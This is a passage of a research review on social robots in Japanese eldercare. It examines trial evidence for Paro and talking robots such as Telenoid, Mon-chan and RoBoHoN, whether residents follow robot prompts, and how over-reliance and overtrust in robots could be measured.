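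The trial also showed a clear novelty effect. In the first week, the working Paro produced significantly more pleasure than the switched-off one, with an effect size of 0.59, but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Compared with usual care, the working Paro's effect on pleasure fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit.

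Some residents were angrier in the early weeks of having Paro. Moyle and colleagues watched the recordings and found that the anger came from a small group and was not aimed at the seal. These residents were angry because the robot had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or the assistant had taken it away.

There are reasons not to dismiss Paro based on this trial. Fifteen minutes is a short session, and many care workers did not complete the agitation ratings. The switched-off seal was also hard to outperform, since it still had the white fur, the big eyes and the weight of a baby in the lap. The trial tested whether Paro needs to respond to people, but testing whether it needs to be cute would require comparing it with a plain cushion.

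### What happens when researchers pool the trials?

A meta-analysis combines several trials into one estimate. Two recent ones reach different conclusions about agitation, although their estimates are nearly the same.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, found that robots significantly reduced agitation, with an effect size of 0.36. Anxiety also fell, although this result is based on only two trials with 102 people in total. The researchers found no significant effect on depression, quality of life or cognitive function.

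Kim and Jeon, in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, searched for trials up to April 2026 and included 34, only one from Japan. Their estimate for agitation came from four trials, all of Paro. The effect size was 0.32 but not statistically significant, because the plausible range ran from slightly below zero to 0.71.

The two teams disagree mostly about how certain the effect is. They chose somewhat different trials, and Fan and colleagues assumed that the agitation trials all estimated a single true effect. Kim and Jeon allowed the true effect to vary from place to place and used a method that widens the plausible range when there are only a few trials. Their assumption is safer because care homes differ in their residents, staff and routines. They also estimated that the effect on agitation in a new care home could range from a large benefit to a slight harm.

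Kim and Jeon found a significant benefit in only one of seven types of outcome, the overall behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia. When they left out one trial at a time, this result was no longer significant in five of six cases. They judged none of the 34 trials to have a low risk of bias, partly because residents and carers know whether they have a robot. Paro probably reduces agitation a little in some homes, but a manager who buys one cannot rely on that effect.

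Fan and colleagues also report that animal-shaped and humanoid robots worked equally well. But neither type clearly improved depression, quality of life or the other outcomes they compared, so the result is weak evidence about whether a robot's looks, such as Paro's eyelids and fur, matter.

Pooling more trials that compare Paro with usual care will not show which of its features help. The umbrella review *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, which covers 16 earlier reviews, reports usual care as the comparison throughout. Kim and Jeon also based their agitation estimate on the Australian trial's usual-care group, not the group with the switched-off seal.

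### The robot or the people around it?

In *Social Shaping of Interactions between Older Adults and the Seal-Like Robot PARO*, Chang, Šabanović and Huber studied Paro in an American nursing home without organising any activities around it. For three months, they put the robot on a table in the public areas for an hour, two or three times a week. Šabanović had earlier worked with Paro's developers, and the researchers expected a good deal of interaction.

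Most people ignored Paro, the seal robot. An average of 47 people were present during a session, more than half of them staff. About nine looked at Paro, six talked about it and three petted it, and someone held it in roughly one of every three or four sessions. Some residents could not see or hear it well in a noisy room. One woman walked past it for weeks before she noticed it, and was delighted when she did.

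Paro was designed to be unpredictable, which sometimes put people off. One resident had enjoyed a long talk with Paro, but the next time she could not understand why it kept looking away. She tried to follow its gaze, then asked whether it was mad at her and wanted her to leave.

Whether residents engaged with Paro depended on other people. A resident with late-stage dementia and severe hearing loss took no interest until a staff member showed her how to pet Paro and talked to her about its movements. Later, encouraged by her family, she talked to it and discussed it with the others at the table. A newcomer saw another resident chatting to the robot and told her, "You are a nut!" After the other woman had left, the newcomer stroked Paro and asked it where it came from.

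In the Australian trial, residents engaged with Paro without a facilitator after an assistant introduced the seal and put it into their hands. In the American home, residents had to notice the seal and decide to approach it. The results may differ because people with dementia need help mainly with getting started.

The trial by Inoue and colleagues fits this reading, although it is weak evidence. They placed Paro in the common rooms of six Japanese group homes for an hour at a time, either once or three times a week, for a month. Staff announced Paro's arrival and invited residents to play, then intervened only if someone monopolised the robot. Among the 85 residents analysed, symptoms did not improve significantly more with three weekly sessions than with one. The burden on carers did improve significantly more with three sessions, falling from 5.8 to 3.0 out of 60, while it rose slightly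 in the once-a-week group.

The pandemic ended that trial early, well short of the planned 147 participants. The trial had no group without Paro, the two groups differed widely at the start, and the care workers who scored the residents knew how often each group saw the robot. Shibata is a co-author, though he took no part in choosing the sites or collecting or analysing the data.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that facilitators help. According to Inoue and colleagues, residents in a Norwegian trial who met Paro in group sessions showed less agitation and depression. In the Australian trial, where each resident had the seal alone, staff ratings of agitation showed no benefit. But the two trials also differed in session length and in how they measured agitation, so the group sessions may not explain the different results. Kim and Jeon found that people generally accepted robots better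 when a dedicated facilitator supported the sessions, but few trials reported on this. Kim and Jeon recommend using care robots to supplement human care, with a facilitator present.

In the Australian figures, the switched-off seal achieved about three-tenths of the working Paro's gain in pleasure over usual care and three-fifths of its reduction in agitation on video. It reduced neutral expressions slightly more than the working Paro. These fractions are very imprecise, and part of the switched-off seal's effect may come from the assistant's visit, which the usual-care group did not get. Still, the figures suggest that the robot's lifelike behaviour matters a lot for holding attention, somewhat for pleasure, and less for calming people.

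We can't make a similar estimate of how much the facilitator contributed, because none of these trials varied both the robot and the facilitator's help. That would take four groups of residents, one for each combination of a working or switched-off Paro, with or without someone to encourage them.

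## What changed when the robots could talk?

Unlike Paro, a talking robot can answer questions, announce breakfast, suggest a walk, ask a woman about her childhood or tell her to stay in bed until a nurse comes. If she confides in it or follows its prompts, that can be a sign of trust. The Japanese studies suggest that some older people follow a talking robot's prompts, especially when staff reinforce them. There is far less evidence that people confided in the robots. Some lost interest within weeks, while others were still talking to theirs after three or four months.

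### A month with ifbot

One early talking robot was ifbot, a pale-green machine 45 centimetres tall that could converse, sing and set trivia quizzes. Reuters' *Robots turn off senior citizens in ageing Japan* (2007) reported that an ifbot at a Kyoto nursing home had sat in a corner for much of the previous two years. The home's director, Yasuko Sawada, said that residents had liked it for about a month before losing interest, and that stuffed animals were more popular.

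One manager's memory of one robot is weak evidence, and it doesn't explain why the residents got bored. But the longer version of the story in the NZ Herald suggests that ifbot was not unusual. Sanyo had stopped making Hopis, a furry pink robot dog that measured blood sugar, blood pressure and temperature, because it sold poorly. Meanwhile, about 3,300 households or other users had an i-pot, an electric kettle that emails relatives twice a day about whether someone has made tea. Even combined with a useful medical function, an endearing design didn't guarantee that older people would want a robot, let alone trust it.

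### A person behind the voice

A human operator can keep a robot's conversation from becoming repetitive. Sabelli, Kanda and Hagita (2011), in *A conversational robot in an elderly care center*, kept a teleoperated robot in a care centre for three and a half months, where it greeted people each day and chatted with them. One non-programmer operated it and updated what it could talk about, because the researchers wanted conditions close to those of a real care centre.

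This was an ethnographic study, in which researchers try to understand a community by spending time in it and talking to its members. *Can We Talk through a Robot As if Face-to-Face?* (Kuwamura, Nishio and Sato, 2016) reports that the people at the centre accepted the robot, and that Sabelli and colleagues did no statistical analysis. Three and a half months is much longer than ifbot's month of popularity, but ifbot had no operator supplying new things to say, so we learn more from the comparison about the operator's contribution than about the robot's.

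Kuwamura and colleagues took more measurements in their own fieldwork with Telenoid, the teleoperated robot that people hold in their arms. They worked with three women with Alzheimer's disease, aged 85, 93 and 96, in a group home in Osaka. Over three months, each woman had ten conversations through Telenoid and ten face to face, each lasting up to about 15 minutes. Five gerontology students took turns as speaker and observer. After each pair of conversations, the speaker and observer both rated, from 1 to 5, qualities such as how smoothly the talk had gone and how cheerful the woman had seemed.

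The 96-year-old, who had moderate dementia, took to Telenoid at once. "You are so cute. I love you," she told it. She hugged and kissed it, which she never did with the students in person. The speakers rated her cheerfulness at 4.4 with Telenoid and 3.6 face to face, and the observers' ratings showed a similar gap. But the observers rated the conversation's quality lower with Telenoid (3.1) than face to face (3.8). Kuwamura and colleagues think this may be because she treated the robot as a child and kept the talk playful.

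She also talked about different things with the robot. Face to face, she described the pleasures of her past in vivid detail, but she asked Telenoid what it wanted to be in the future. The 93-year-old, who also had moderate dementia, likewise talked about herself to the students and asked the robot more questions. Both women showed affection for the childlike robot, but they did not confide in it more than they did in a person. This makes sense, because adults who are fond of a child usually ask about the child's life instead of sharing their own troubles.

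The 85-year-old had severe dementia and scored 0 on the MMSE. She played peekaboo with Telenoid, but the speakers thought she talked less with them through it than in person (2.2 compared with 3.0). One speaker said that holding hands and making eye contact mattered with her and were difficult to convey through the robot.

The women's interest in Telenoid did not fade. Their conversations with it lasted about 13 minutes on average, compared with 12 minutes face to face, because they kept talking after the experimenters had told them the session was over. Ratings for the last five sessions were no worse than those for the first five. Kuwamura and colleagues suggest that this was because the women had forgotten the earlier meetings, so the robot still seemed new to them each week.

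The ratings have other weaknesses. With 14 ratings for each woman, one or two differences could easily have arisen by chance, and the students knew whether they were rating a conversation with a robot or a person. Care workers were too busy to set Telenoid up properly, so the fieldwork relied on experimenters and volunteers.

Kuwamura and colleagues also suggest that someone speaking through Telenoid might be able to persuade residents with dementia to get up or eat lunch when they refuse. The fieldwork did not test this. If it worked, residents would do what a staff member wanted, perhaps without knowing who had asked, which is a matter of consent as well as trust.

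### A talking doll and its silent copy

Kabochan is a 28-centimetre doll that looks, sounds and moves like a three-year-old boy. It has sensors for light, sound and motion, and talks and nods by itself. *Effect of a human-type communication robot on cognitive function in elderly women* (Tanaka, Ishii and colleagues, 2012) compared it with a doll of the same shape that didn't talk or nod. The comparison resembles the Australian trial of Paro against a switched-off seal, except that the participants took the dolls home.

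Tanaka and colleagues recruited 40 women aged 66 to 84 who lived alone and did not have dementia. They randomly assigned each woman to live with one of the two dolls for eight weeks, keeping the groups similar in age and MMSE score. They analysed data from 34 women, 18 with the talking doll and 16 with the silent one.

Among the women with the talking doll, scores rose for the MMSE, everyday judgement and verbal memory. The level of cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, fell in their saliva. None of these measures improved significantly in the other group. More of the women with the talking doll also said it relieved fatigue, raised their motivation or had a healing effect. Depression scores didn't change in either group.

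Tanaka and colleagues tested whether each group had changed since the start, but did not directly test whether one group had changed more than the other, so this is weaker evidence for talk than it sounds. Suppose the women with the talking doll gained 1.2 points on average and the women with the silent doll gained 0.8. The larger gain might narrowly reach statistical significance and the smaller one narrowly miss it, even though the difference of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

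The researchers also left out two women who had misused the silent doll and one whose talking doll had a technical fault. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Leaving out the woman with the faulty doll also makes the results less representative of everyday use, since some buyers will get faulty dolls.

The women filled in a daily questionnaire that included their communication with the doll, but Tanaka and colleagues drew conclusions about thinking, stress and mood, not about whether anyone told the doll her troubles or did what it suggested. All the women had normal cognition, so we cannot tell from the results how someone with dementia would respond.

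### Did people do what the robots suggested?

The best evidence comes from a large national trial in fiscal 2016, whose results appeared on the website of AMED, Japan's medical research agency. *介護分野におけるコミュニケーションロボットの活用に関する大規模実証試験報告書*, by Yayoi Okawa of AIST (2017), describes 19 robot models in 96 facilities, mostly nursing homes. The organisers excluded people with dementia or aphasia (a loss of language that often follows a stroke) because they wanted participants who could understand the robots well enough to use them.

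Staff first observed the participants for four weeks without a robot, and the organisers dropped anyone who improved during that time. The others then used a robot for eight weeks. Care workers, nurses or doctors at each facility scored them on 59 everyday activities, such as washing, dressing and walking, and on how much they moved about and went out. Of the 930 people who started, 866 finished, and 296 of those (34.2 percent) improved.

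Okawa attributes these improvements to the robots, which goes too far because the study had no group without a robot. The four weeks of observation screened out people who were already getting better, but they lasted only half as long as the robot period. Someone who'd had a bad month could also have returned to normal without any help. With 59 activities scored, people had many ways to count as improved, and the published tables do not compare those who got worse with those who got better.

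The trial grouped the robots by what they did. Some of the responsive ones only made animal sounds.

| Type of robot | What it did | People who finished | Improved overall | Became more active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-detecting (one model) | Noticed when someone had been in bed or in their room for a long time, and spoke to them | 154 | 38.3% | 9.1% |
| Responsive | Reacted to touch, speech or its surroundings | 224 | 33.9% | 5.4% |
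| Programme-leading | Led exercise, quizzes or other recreation at set times | 488 | 33.0% | 3.9% |

The overall results are so similar that much of the improvement may have had little to do with the type of robot. More people improved in self-care (114) and movement (90) than in communication (64). The state-detecting robot did best at making people more active, the outcome it addressed most directly.

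This robot's results varied widely between organisations. Among the six that started with at least 20 participants, the share who improved ranged from 4.5 to 81.5 percent. They all used the same model, so the robot's voice and appearance cannot explain the difference.

Okawa attributes this result mainly to what the staff did. After half an hour, for example, the robot might suggest going to the dining room. At the most successful organisation, the suggestion also sent sound and pictures to a care worker's phone or a staff room computer. The care worker then checked whether the resident had set off, and watched over or helped anyone who was not safe alone. Staff put books, newspapers, videos and tea things in the day room to give residents a reason to stay there. The two organisations with the worst results had installed the robot without planning how to use it.

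Okawa also describes an 88-year-old woman who had used a wheelchair since fracturing her spine. She spent most of the day in bed and needed a care worker to prompt her to move between the bed and the wheelchair. Two weeks after she started using the robot, she made the move with only its prompts. A week later she needed no prompting, and by the eighth week she was walking to the dining room alone with a walking frame.

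This is a clear example of someone following a robot's suggestion when a mistake could have hurt her. She also seems to have become more independent, since she soon stopped needing the prompts. But Okawa chose a success story, and the staff had changed the woman's care plan as well as giving her a robot. It is also hard to tell how much she trusted the robot and how much she trusted the care workers who she knew would come if she fell.

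Some care workers presented their own suggestions as coming from responsive robots. For instance, they told residents that the robot wanted to go outside, and the residents became more active. Only certain facilities did this, but it shows that people can act on advice attributed to a robot even when the robot gave none.

Talking was not essential either. Twenty-eight people at three facilities tried two robots that made animal sounds. Ten improved with a small robot that they could carry on their laps, and three improved with a larger one that mostly stayed in the day room. Thirteen people carried the small robot nearly all day while staff encouraged them to do more, and seven of them improved. Three of the 15 who used it at set times improved. These numbers are tiny, but they again suggest that how staff used a robot mattered a great deal.

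Among the 76 people who used the state-detecting robot for the full 24 weeks, the gains lasted, which is encouraging, but they didn't grow. The share who had improved was 53.9 percent after eight weeks and the same after 24. Among all 154 people still in the trial at eight weeks, the share was only 38.3 percent, so the apparent rise to 53.9 percent came from people leaving the trial.

Not everyone welcomed the prompts. Okawa warns that repetitive or badly timed prompts can lead people to reject the robot, and recommends varying the wording because people get bored with the same phrases. Repetition may also explain what happened to ifbot, since it had a limited stock of quizzes and songs.

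### Reminders by the bed

Obayashi and colleagues' studies include people with dementia or look more closely at life in nursing homes. *Enhancing older people's activity and participation with socially assistive robots* (Obayashi, Kodate and Masuyama, 2018) followed 67 people in five Japanese nursing homes for 24 weeks. It used three types of robot and, unlike the national trial, had a control group. The robot users improved more than the control group on the activities the researchers had targeted, with significant gains in communication, self-care and social life.

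The researchers did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also included personal care plans and targets. Planning seemed to matter a lot in the national trial, so the robots may not account for all of the improvement.

Two reviews provide some evidence about residents with dementia. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*, describes an eight-week study in which residents had either Cota or Palro on their bedside tables. Cota reminded them about tasks, while Palro provided conversation and recreation. Residents became more fluent and interacted more with other people. A 2024 review, *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care*, reports that quality of life improved for people using Cota and Palro, and that those with moderate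 or severe dementia gained more than those with mild dementia. People with severe dementia may therefore still benefit from a talking robot, though people who start with worse scores also have more room to improve.

The 2026 review also covers a four-day study of Sota, another talking robot. After Sota arrived, residents' conversations with each other rose from an average of 1.5 to 10.3, and their conversations with care workers from 11.3 to 14.5. They talked to the robot four times on the first day and eight on the fourth. Sota seems to have given residents something to talk about, as Paro did in the care house. But four days is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and ifbot would probably have done well over that period too.

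In *Assessing the Impact of an Original Soft Communicative Robot*, Obayashi, Kodate and Masuyama (2021) describe a robot they developed with care workers at a nursing home. The workers had found that hard-shelled robots seemed cold, and that residents couldn't hear them properly from the bedside table. The new robot, Mon-chan, is a plush monster about ten centimetres tall that hangs on the bed rail. The team gave it a lower voice and slower speech, and enlarged its paws so it would stay on the rail.

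Mon-chan's conversations are scripted. It tells every resident that breakfast is on its way, and reminds some that they have a bath or a calligraphy class that day. At night, if a camera detects a resident starting to get up, Mon-chan asks what has happened. If she says she needs the toilet, it tells her that staff will be there soon and asks her to wait.

That request requires a lot of performance trust. A resident who waits is relying on the alert to reach a care worker and on the care worker to come in time. She might fall if she gets up by herself, but if she waits and nobody comes, she may wet the bed and will have good reason to ignore the robot the next night.

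The team tested Mon-chan for four weeks in early 2020 in a home with 30 residents, whose average age was almost 87. Staff assessed mood and well-being before and after, and researchers analysed three-minute videos of residents with the robot in its talking and silent modes. They report that the talking robot reduced residents' psychosocial burden, a measure that includes sadness, anxiety and withdrawal. But the silent plush toy helped produce positive engagement, including smiles, talk and touching.

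The study was small and had no comparison group without Mon-chan, but the result fits Sawada's remark about stuffed animals. Speech may be useful for telling people what is about to happen, but it may not be what makes them fond of a robot. The researchers measured mood and engagement, not how often residents waited when Mon-chan asked them to, so the study doesn't show whether people trusted that request, the robot's most important message.

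### Four months with RoBoHoN

In a private home there is often nobody to reword a prompt or start a conversation. For *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone* (2025), Nagata, Satake and colleagues lent Sharp's small humanoid, RoBoHoN, to 11 people for 16 weeks. Most had mild dementia or milder cognitive problems. The robot followed scripts, so it could answer a simple request such as "sing a song" but not a complicated remark.

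Nine people finished and two dropped out. One of the two was annoyed that the robot kept interrupting video calls with her family, and the other said she had no time to play with it. The rest found it easy to use, with an average usability score of 81.7 out of 100. Loneliness and depression scores fell a little, but not significantly. There was no control group, and the participants were less lonely than average for older Japanese people at the start. Nagata and colleagues calculate that a proper trial of the effect on loneliness would need about 120 people per group, allowing for dropouts.

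Six of the interviewees, who included relatives and other carers, complained that the robot replied slowly or not at all. Some people also had trouble knowing when to speak, because they had to wait for the robot's eyes to change colour. One woman said that the robot had difficulty keeping up a conversation and that she would have liked it to respond, but she also said she was happy just to have talked to it, even if it did not reply.

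This is closer to confiding than anything in the Telenoid or Kabochan studies, but people can enjoy talking aloud without revealing anything private. Nagata and colleagues customised the robot to keep conversation logs but did not report what people told it. Only one carer raised a concern about recording. The others may have trusted the robot with what they said, or they may not have thought about it.

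The most worrying comment came from an 89-year-old woman with mild dementia. "This robot is the only thing I can talk to now," she said, adding that she couldn't see anyone and had ended up all alone. At the start she had the lowest loneliness score of the nine, although she had the fewest social contacts. Either she became much lonelier or the questionnaire had not measured how she felt accurately. The study took place during the pandemic, which may be why she had no visitors, so her comment is not evidence that the robot had replaced them. Other studies by the same group address dependency by looking at what happened when researchers took RoBoHoN out of people's homes.

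Participants and carers wanted the robot to do more. Five asked for reminders, and one participant wanted a warning if she went out with the gas on. So people who already enjoy a robot's company may be willing to give it jobs where failure could be dangerous. *The Long-Term Use of Communication Robots by Users of Visiting Healthcare Services* (2025) describes a step towards such jobs, with Palro placed beside patients' beds both to provide company and to help monitor their health.

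Newer trials in care facilities have not produced stronger results. *令和６年度介護ロボット実用化促進事業委託における集計及び分析業務* (Kanagawa University of Human Services, 2025) analysed a prefectural programme from fiscal 2024. The average well-being score of people who used communication robots rose from 14.2 to 15.2 on the WHO-5, a five-question scale from 0 to 25. The increase was not statistically significant, and all the data came from facilities that had introduced robots.

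### From scripts to language models

In 2016, Kuwamura and colleagues thought artificial intelligence was too limited to hold a good conversation, so they saw a human operator as the practical solution. Nagata and colleagues now suggest using large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can reply to almost anything. A care home could then offer open-ended conversation like Telenoid's without having to find a student operator.

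A language model would solve only some of the problems RoBoHoN's users described. It could follow a complicated remark and avoid repeating itself, which might help keep people interested. But Nagata and colleagues also blame the internet connection and speech recognition for poor replies. One carer said RoBoHoN responded badly when the television was on, and a robot with a language model would still need to pick up speech over that noise.

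Nagata and colleagues also warn that a language model could contradict what a user believes or remembers. Suppose a woman with dementia tells the robot that her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home for dinner. A scripted robot would probably not understand her. A language model might understand and either tell her he is dead, which could be very upsetting, or go along with her and ask what she is cooking. The researchers see particular risks for people with memory problems or psychosis.

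The change also matters for anyone who follows a robot's suggestions. Mon-chan's developers and care workers could read every sentence before a resident heard it, and check that the calligraphy class was that afternoon. With a language model, staff can set rules for what the robot says, but they cannot read each reply in advance. A resident who has learned to rely on Mon-chan's announcements would have no easy way to tell that a new robot with the same plush body and voice was making up its answers as it spoke.

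## Did residents trust the robots more than they deserved?

Some residents may have trusted the robots too much, but we can't tell how many from the Japanese field studies. To identify excessive trust, researchers have to record when a robot was wrong and what the resident did next. These studies mostly recorded moods, smiles and conversations. The closest evidence comes from other countries, and much of it from people in their twenties. It suggests that a robot's face can raise trust a little, and that older people who like a robot still lose trust in it when it makes a serious mistake.

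### How to measure misplaced trust

MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an essay about medical advice from AI, links too much trust to following incorrect recommendations and too little trust to rejecting helpful ones. Researchers can count both errors:

- **Over-reliance** is the share of a system's wrong outputs that the user follows.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of its correct outputs that the user ignores.

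In a hypothetical care house, a robot gives each of three residents 100 reminders about baths, meals and classes, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Mrs Ito follows every reminder. Mrs Mori checks her wall calendar first, which saves her from eight of the wrong reminders, but she sometimes misreads it and ignores nine correct ones. Mrs Ueda has dementia and can't use the calendar. She feels that the robot is sometimes wrong, so she ignores one reminder in ten, more or less at random.

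| Hypothetical resident | Wrong reminders followed | Over-reliance | Correct reminders ignored | Under-reliance | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Ito, who always obeys | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 of 90 | 0% | 90 |
| Mrs Mori, who checks | 2 of 10 | 20% | 9 of 90 | 10% | 89 |
| Mrs Ueda, who guesses | 9 of 10 | 90% | 9 of 90 | 10% | 82 |

Mrs Ito and Mrs Mori do about equally well overall, so which habit is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Checking is worthwhile for Mrs Mori if following a wrong reminder is more than 1.125 times as bad as ignoring a correct one. The choice hardly matters for calligraphy classes, but it matters a great deal for pills if a second dose is more dangerous than a late one.

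Mrs Ueda would do better if she obeyed every time. Someone with no other source of information may be right to follow a robot that is correct nine times out of ten, so a high over-reliance rate doesn't prove that their trust is foolish. It would be more worrying if she obeyed just as often after the robot got worse. A careful study would lower the robot's accuracy, say from 90 percent to 60 percent, and see whether people noticed.

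Liking and acceptance scores don't measure either rate. All three women might adore the robot and give it five out of five, or Mrs Ito might dislike it and obey only because she thinks the staff want her to.

People can even say one thing about machines and do the opposite. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which older adults tended to rely too much on imperfect automation, perhaps because a weaker working memory makes it harder to spot errors, remember past failures and think of alternatives. Yet in opinion surveys, older adults were more negative about self-driving cars than younger adults were. Surveys alone might therefore suggest that older people are not at risk of trusting machines too much.

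### Did anyone measure it in Japan?

The best available review, *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025), includes no Japanese eldercare study of whether residents trusted robots too much. It covers 47 studies from 2013 to 2024 on older adults' trust in robots, and only one had authors based in Japan. None of the field studies of Paro, Telenoid, Kabochan, Mon-chan or RoBoHoN measured over-reliance either. Such a study may still exist, because the review included only English-language papers with "trust" and "robot" in the title or abstract, and some important Japanese trials are available only in Japanese.

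The one Japanese paper in the review used Palro, the tabletop humanoid, in a Give-Some game, where each player gains by keeping their own stake but both do better if both give. The researchers compared a model of trust with people's behavior, the cooperation they expected and their impressions of the robot. The trust studied here is closer to relational trust than to performance trust, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would follow bad advice from Palro.

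The gap exists outside Japan too. Of the 47 studies, 24 used established questionnaires and another 18 used questions the researchers wrote themselves. Many of the questionnaires measure acceptance as a proxy for trust. The Almere questionnaire, one of the two most common, includes the item "I would trust the robot if it gave me advice", which people can agree with even if the robot they met has never given them advice.

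Only 23 of the studies had people interact with a real robot, and just five of those took place in homes. Thirteen others used pictures, videos or simulations, and the rest used no robot at all. Most participants were healthy, though nearly everyone in a Japanese nursing home needs heavy care. Gul and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with records of behaviour, such as how often a person interrupts the robot or takes over from it.

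A reliance study needs to show how people respond to both good and bad prompts from a robot, and the Japanese studies apparently cover only the good ones. In the national trial of 2016, for example, an 88-year-old woman got out of bed when a robot prompted her, but we don't know whether she would have followed a bad prompt. The trial's report also warned that people may reject a robot that repeats itself or speaks at the wrong moment, which hints at under-reliance.

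A Japanese care home could collect the missing half of the evidence with fairly little effort. Suppose Mon-chan, the plush monster on the bed rail, made three announcements a day to each of 30 residents for four weeks, or 2,520 in all. If last-minute timetable changes made 2 percent of these wrong, researchers could study about 50 natural mistakes without having to deceive anyone with dementia. Staff would only have to note which residents acted on a wrong announcement, for example by getting ready for a cancelled bath. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend judging care robots by their false alarms per day and the time they take to recover from faults, so some of this record could come from ordinary quality checks.

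### Eight lessons with Pepper

The most relevant study of attachment and trust in older people is British. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), van Maris, Zook and colleagues took Pepper to two retirement villages, where it taught residents about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient and Modern Worlds. Each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks. The researchers analysed data from 14 people aged 61 to 90.

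The researchers wanted to know whether displays of emotion would mislead people or make them attached. Ten of the 14 participants had four sessions with an emotive Pepper and four with a neutral one, in varying order. The other four, the control group, met only the neutral version. The emotive Pepper raised its voice, chin and arms and talked faster when the topic was happy, and did the reverse when it was sad. A hidden experimenter decided when Pepper should continue, because its speech recognition was not good enough.

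The emotive behaviour made little difference. Among the ten participants who met both versions of Pepper, answers after the emotive sessions did not differ significantly from those after the neutral ones. These participants saw Pepper as more of a social being than the control group did, and agreed more strongly with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper", but their overall attachment was not significantly higher.

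Attachment was mostly low or medium and didn't grow over the four weeks, though van Maris and colleagues had expected it to. Two people were already highly attached at the first measurement, after four sessions, and stayed that way.

Average trust in Pepper rose with attachment, from 2.75 on a five-point scale among people with low attachment to 3.25 among those with medium attachment and 3.75 among those with high attachment. Van Maris and colleagues warn that attached users may be at greater risk of trusting a robot too much and becoming dependent on it.

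This worry is reasonable, but the scores can't confirm it. The top group had only two people, so one different answer could have changed the pattern. The published statistics also imply that the researchers compared 24 sets of answers from only 14 people. They must have counted some people twice, which makes the link look more certain than it is. Even if the link is real, people may have grown fond of Pepper because they found it reliable, rather than the other way around.

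Nor do we know that 3.75 was too high. Pepper recited prepared facts about famous monuments while a person controlled the timing, so it may have deserved a five. The researchers could have tested over-reliance by adding a few false facts to the lessons and quizzing everyone at the end, but they were studying emotional deception and had no particular reason to.

After the last session, the researchers explained their idea of emotional deception, in which a robot's show of feeling may give people a wrong picture of its abilities. Three of the 14 participants thought Pepper had been deceptive, but they found this acceptable because a more machine-like robot would have been unpleasant to deal with. Two of the three were the highly attached participants, so the people fondest of Pepper could still describe what it was doing, at least when asked. Most of the others said they thought of it as a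 machine or a tool.

Interview answers and questionnaire scores sometimes conflicted. Four people said they would miss Pepper, but two of them had low attachment scores. Van Maris and colleagues suggest these two might have missed the visits rather than the robot.

These residents were better off than most people in Japanese care. Thirteen were married or in a relationship and said they weren't lonely. The researchers excluded two people who did badly on a test of memory and reasoning. Van Maris and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of people with mild cognitive impairment, who scored higher on nearly all measures of acceptance and perception. That study used a different robot in a different situation, so the comparison is only weak evidence that such people are easier to win over.

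### Can a face win trust?

Endearing design could cause overtrust directly if people assume that a robot with a cute face is reliable. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, tested this with Furhat, a robot head whose face is projected onto a mask, so researchers can change it in seconds. They made eight faces by combining large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. They expected faces closer to the baby schema, with large round eyes and thin eyebrows, to seem more trustworthy.

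Thirty-two people, with an average age of 25, rated each face on statements such as "I can trust the robot". They also played a Trust Game with each one, in which an investor receives tokens and chooses how many to give to a partner. The gift is multiplied, typically by three or four, and the partner decides how much to give back. The more an investor expects the partner to be fair, the more they should give. The reward was a chance to win a £25 voucher.

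Participants rated faces with round eyes as more trustworthy than faces with narrow eyes, and risked more tokens on them. The average rating across four faces of each type was about 4.3 out of 7 for round eyes and 3.7 for narrow eyes. But large eyes didn't increase trust overall. The most trusted face had small round eyes and thin eyebrows, and some participants found the large eyes "very intense" or alien. These results support only part of the baby-schema idea, although the large eyes may have been too large for the face.

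Barrow and Moore never told the players how much any robot gave back, so players had only a robot's face to judge it by. The shape of its eyes affected how much they risked, even though it didn't indicate how honest the robot was. This is the clearest evidence here that appearance can lead people to trust a robot more or less than it deserves.

The effect is also small, and it was measured on young people's first impressions. A resident who has lived with a robot for two months has seen it succeed and fail many times, and that experience may affect her trust more than the robot's eyes do. A resident who can't remember those two months may form a first impression again every morning. As far as the studies here show, nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that experience will correct the impression a misleading face gives in dementia care.

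Charm might also lead to too little trust. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes an experiment in which young men talked to a Pepper whose conversation failed. Eye contact, gestures and conversational feedback can make people expect a competent partner, so a failure may disappoint them more than the same failure in a plain machine. Shibata had the same problem with his robot cat and chose a seal partly to avoid it.

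### Following a robot that is wrong

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, which did not involve cuteness. A robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed people away from the door they had come in by and towards an exit they didn't know. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it make mistakes. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still failed to leave by the safe way they had come in.

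The robot had wheels and lit-up arms. People followed it either because it seemed to have a job to do in an emergency or because they had no time to think. People can therefore trust a robot too much even when it isn't endearing.

Another explanation for results like these is that people trust whoever provided the robot. Gul and colleagues describe an experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were keen to take part in research and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. They may have trusted the university not to hurt them. Care home residents may likewise follow a robot because they trust the staff who put it there, which may be sensible if the staff monitor it.

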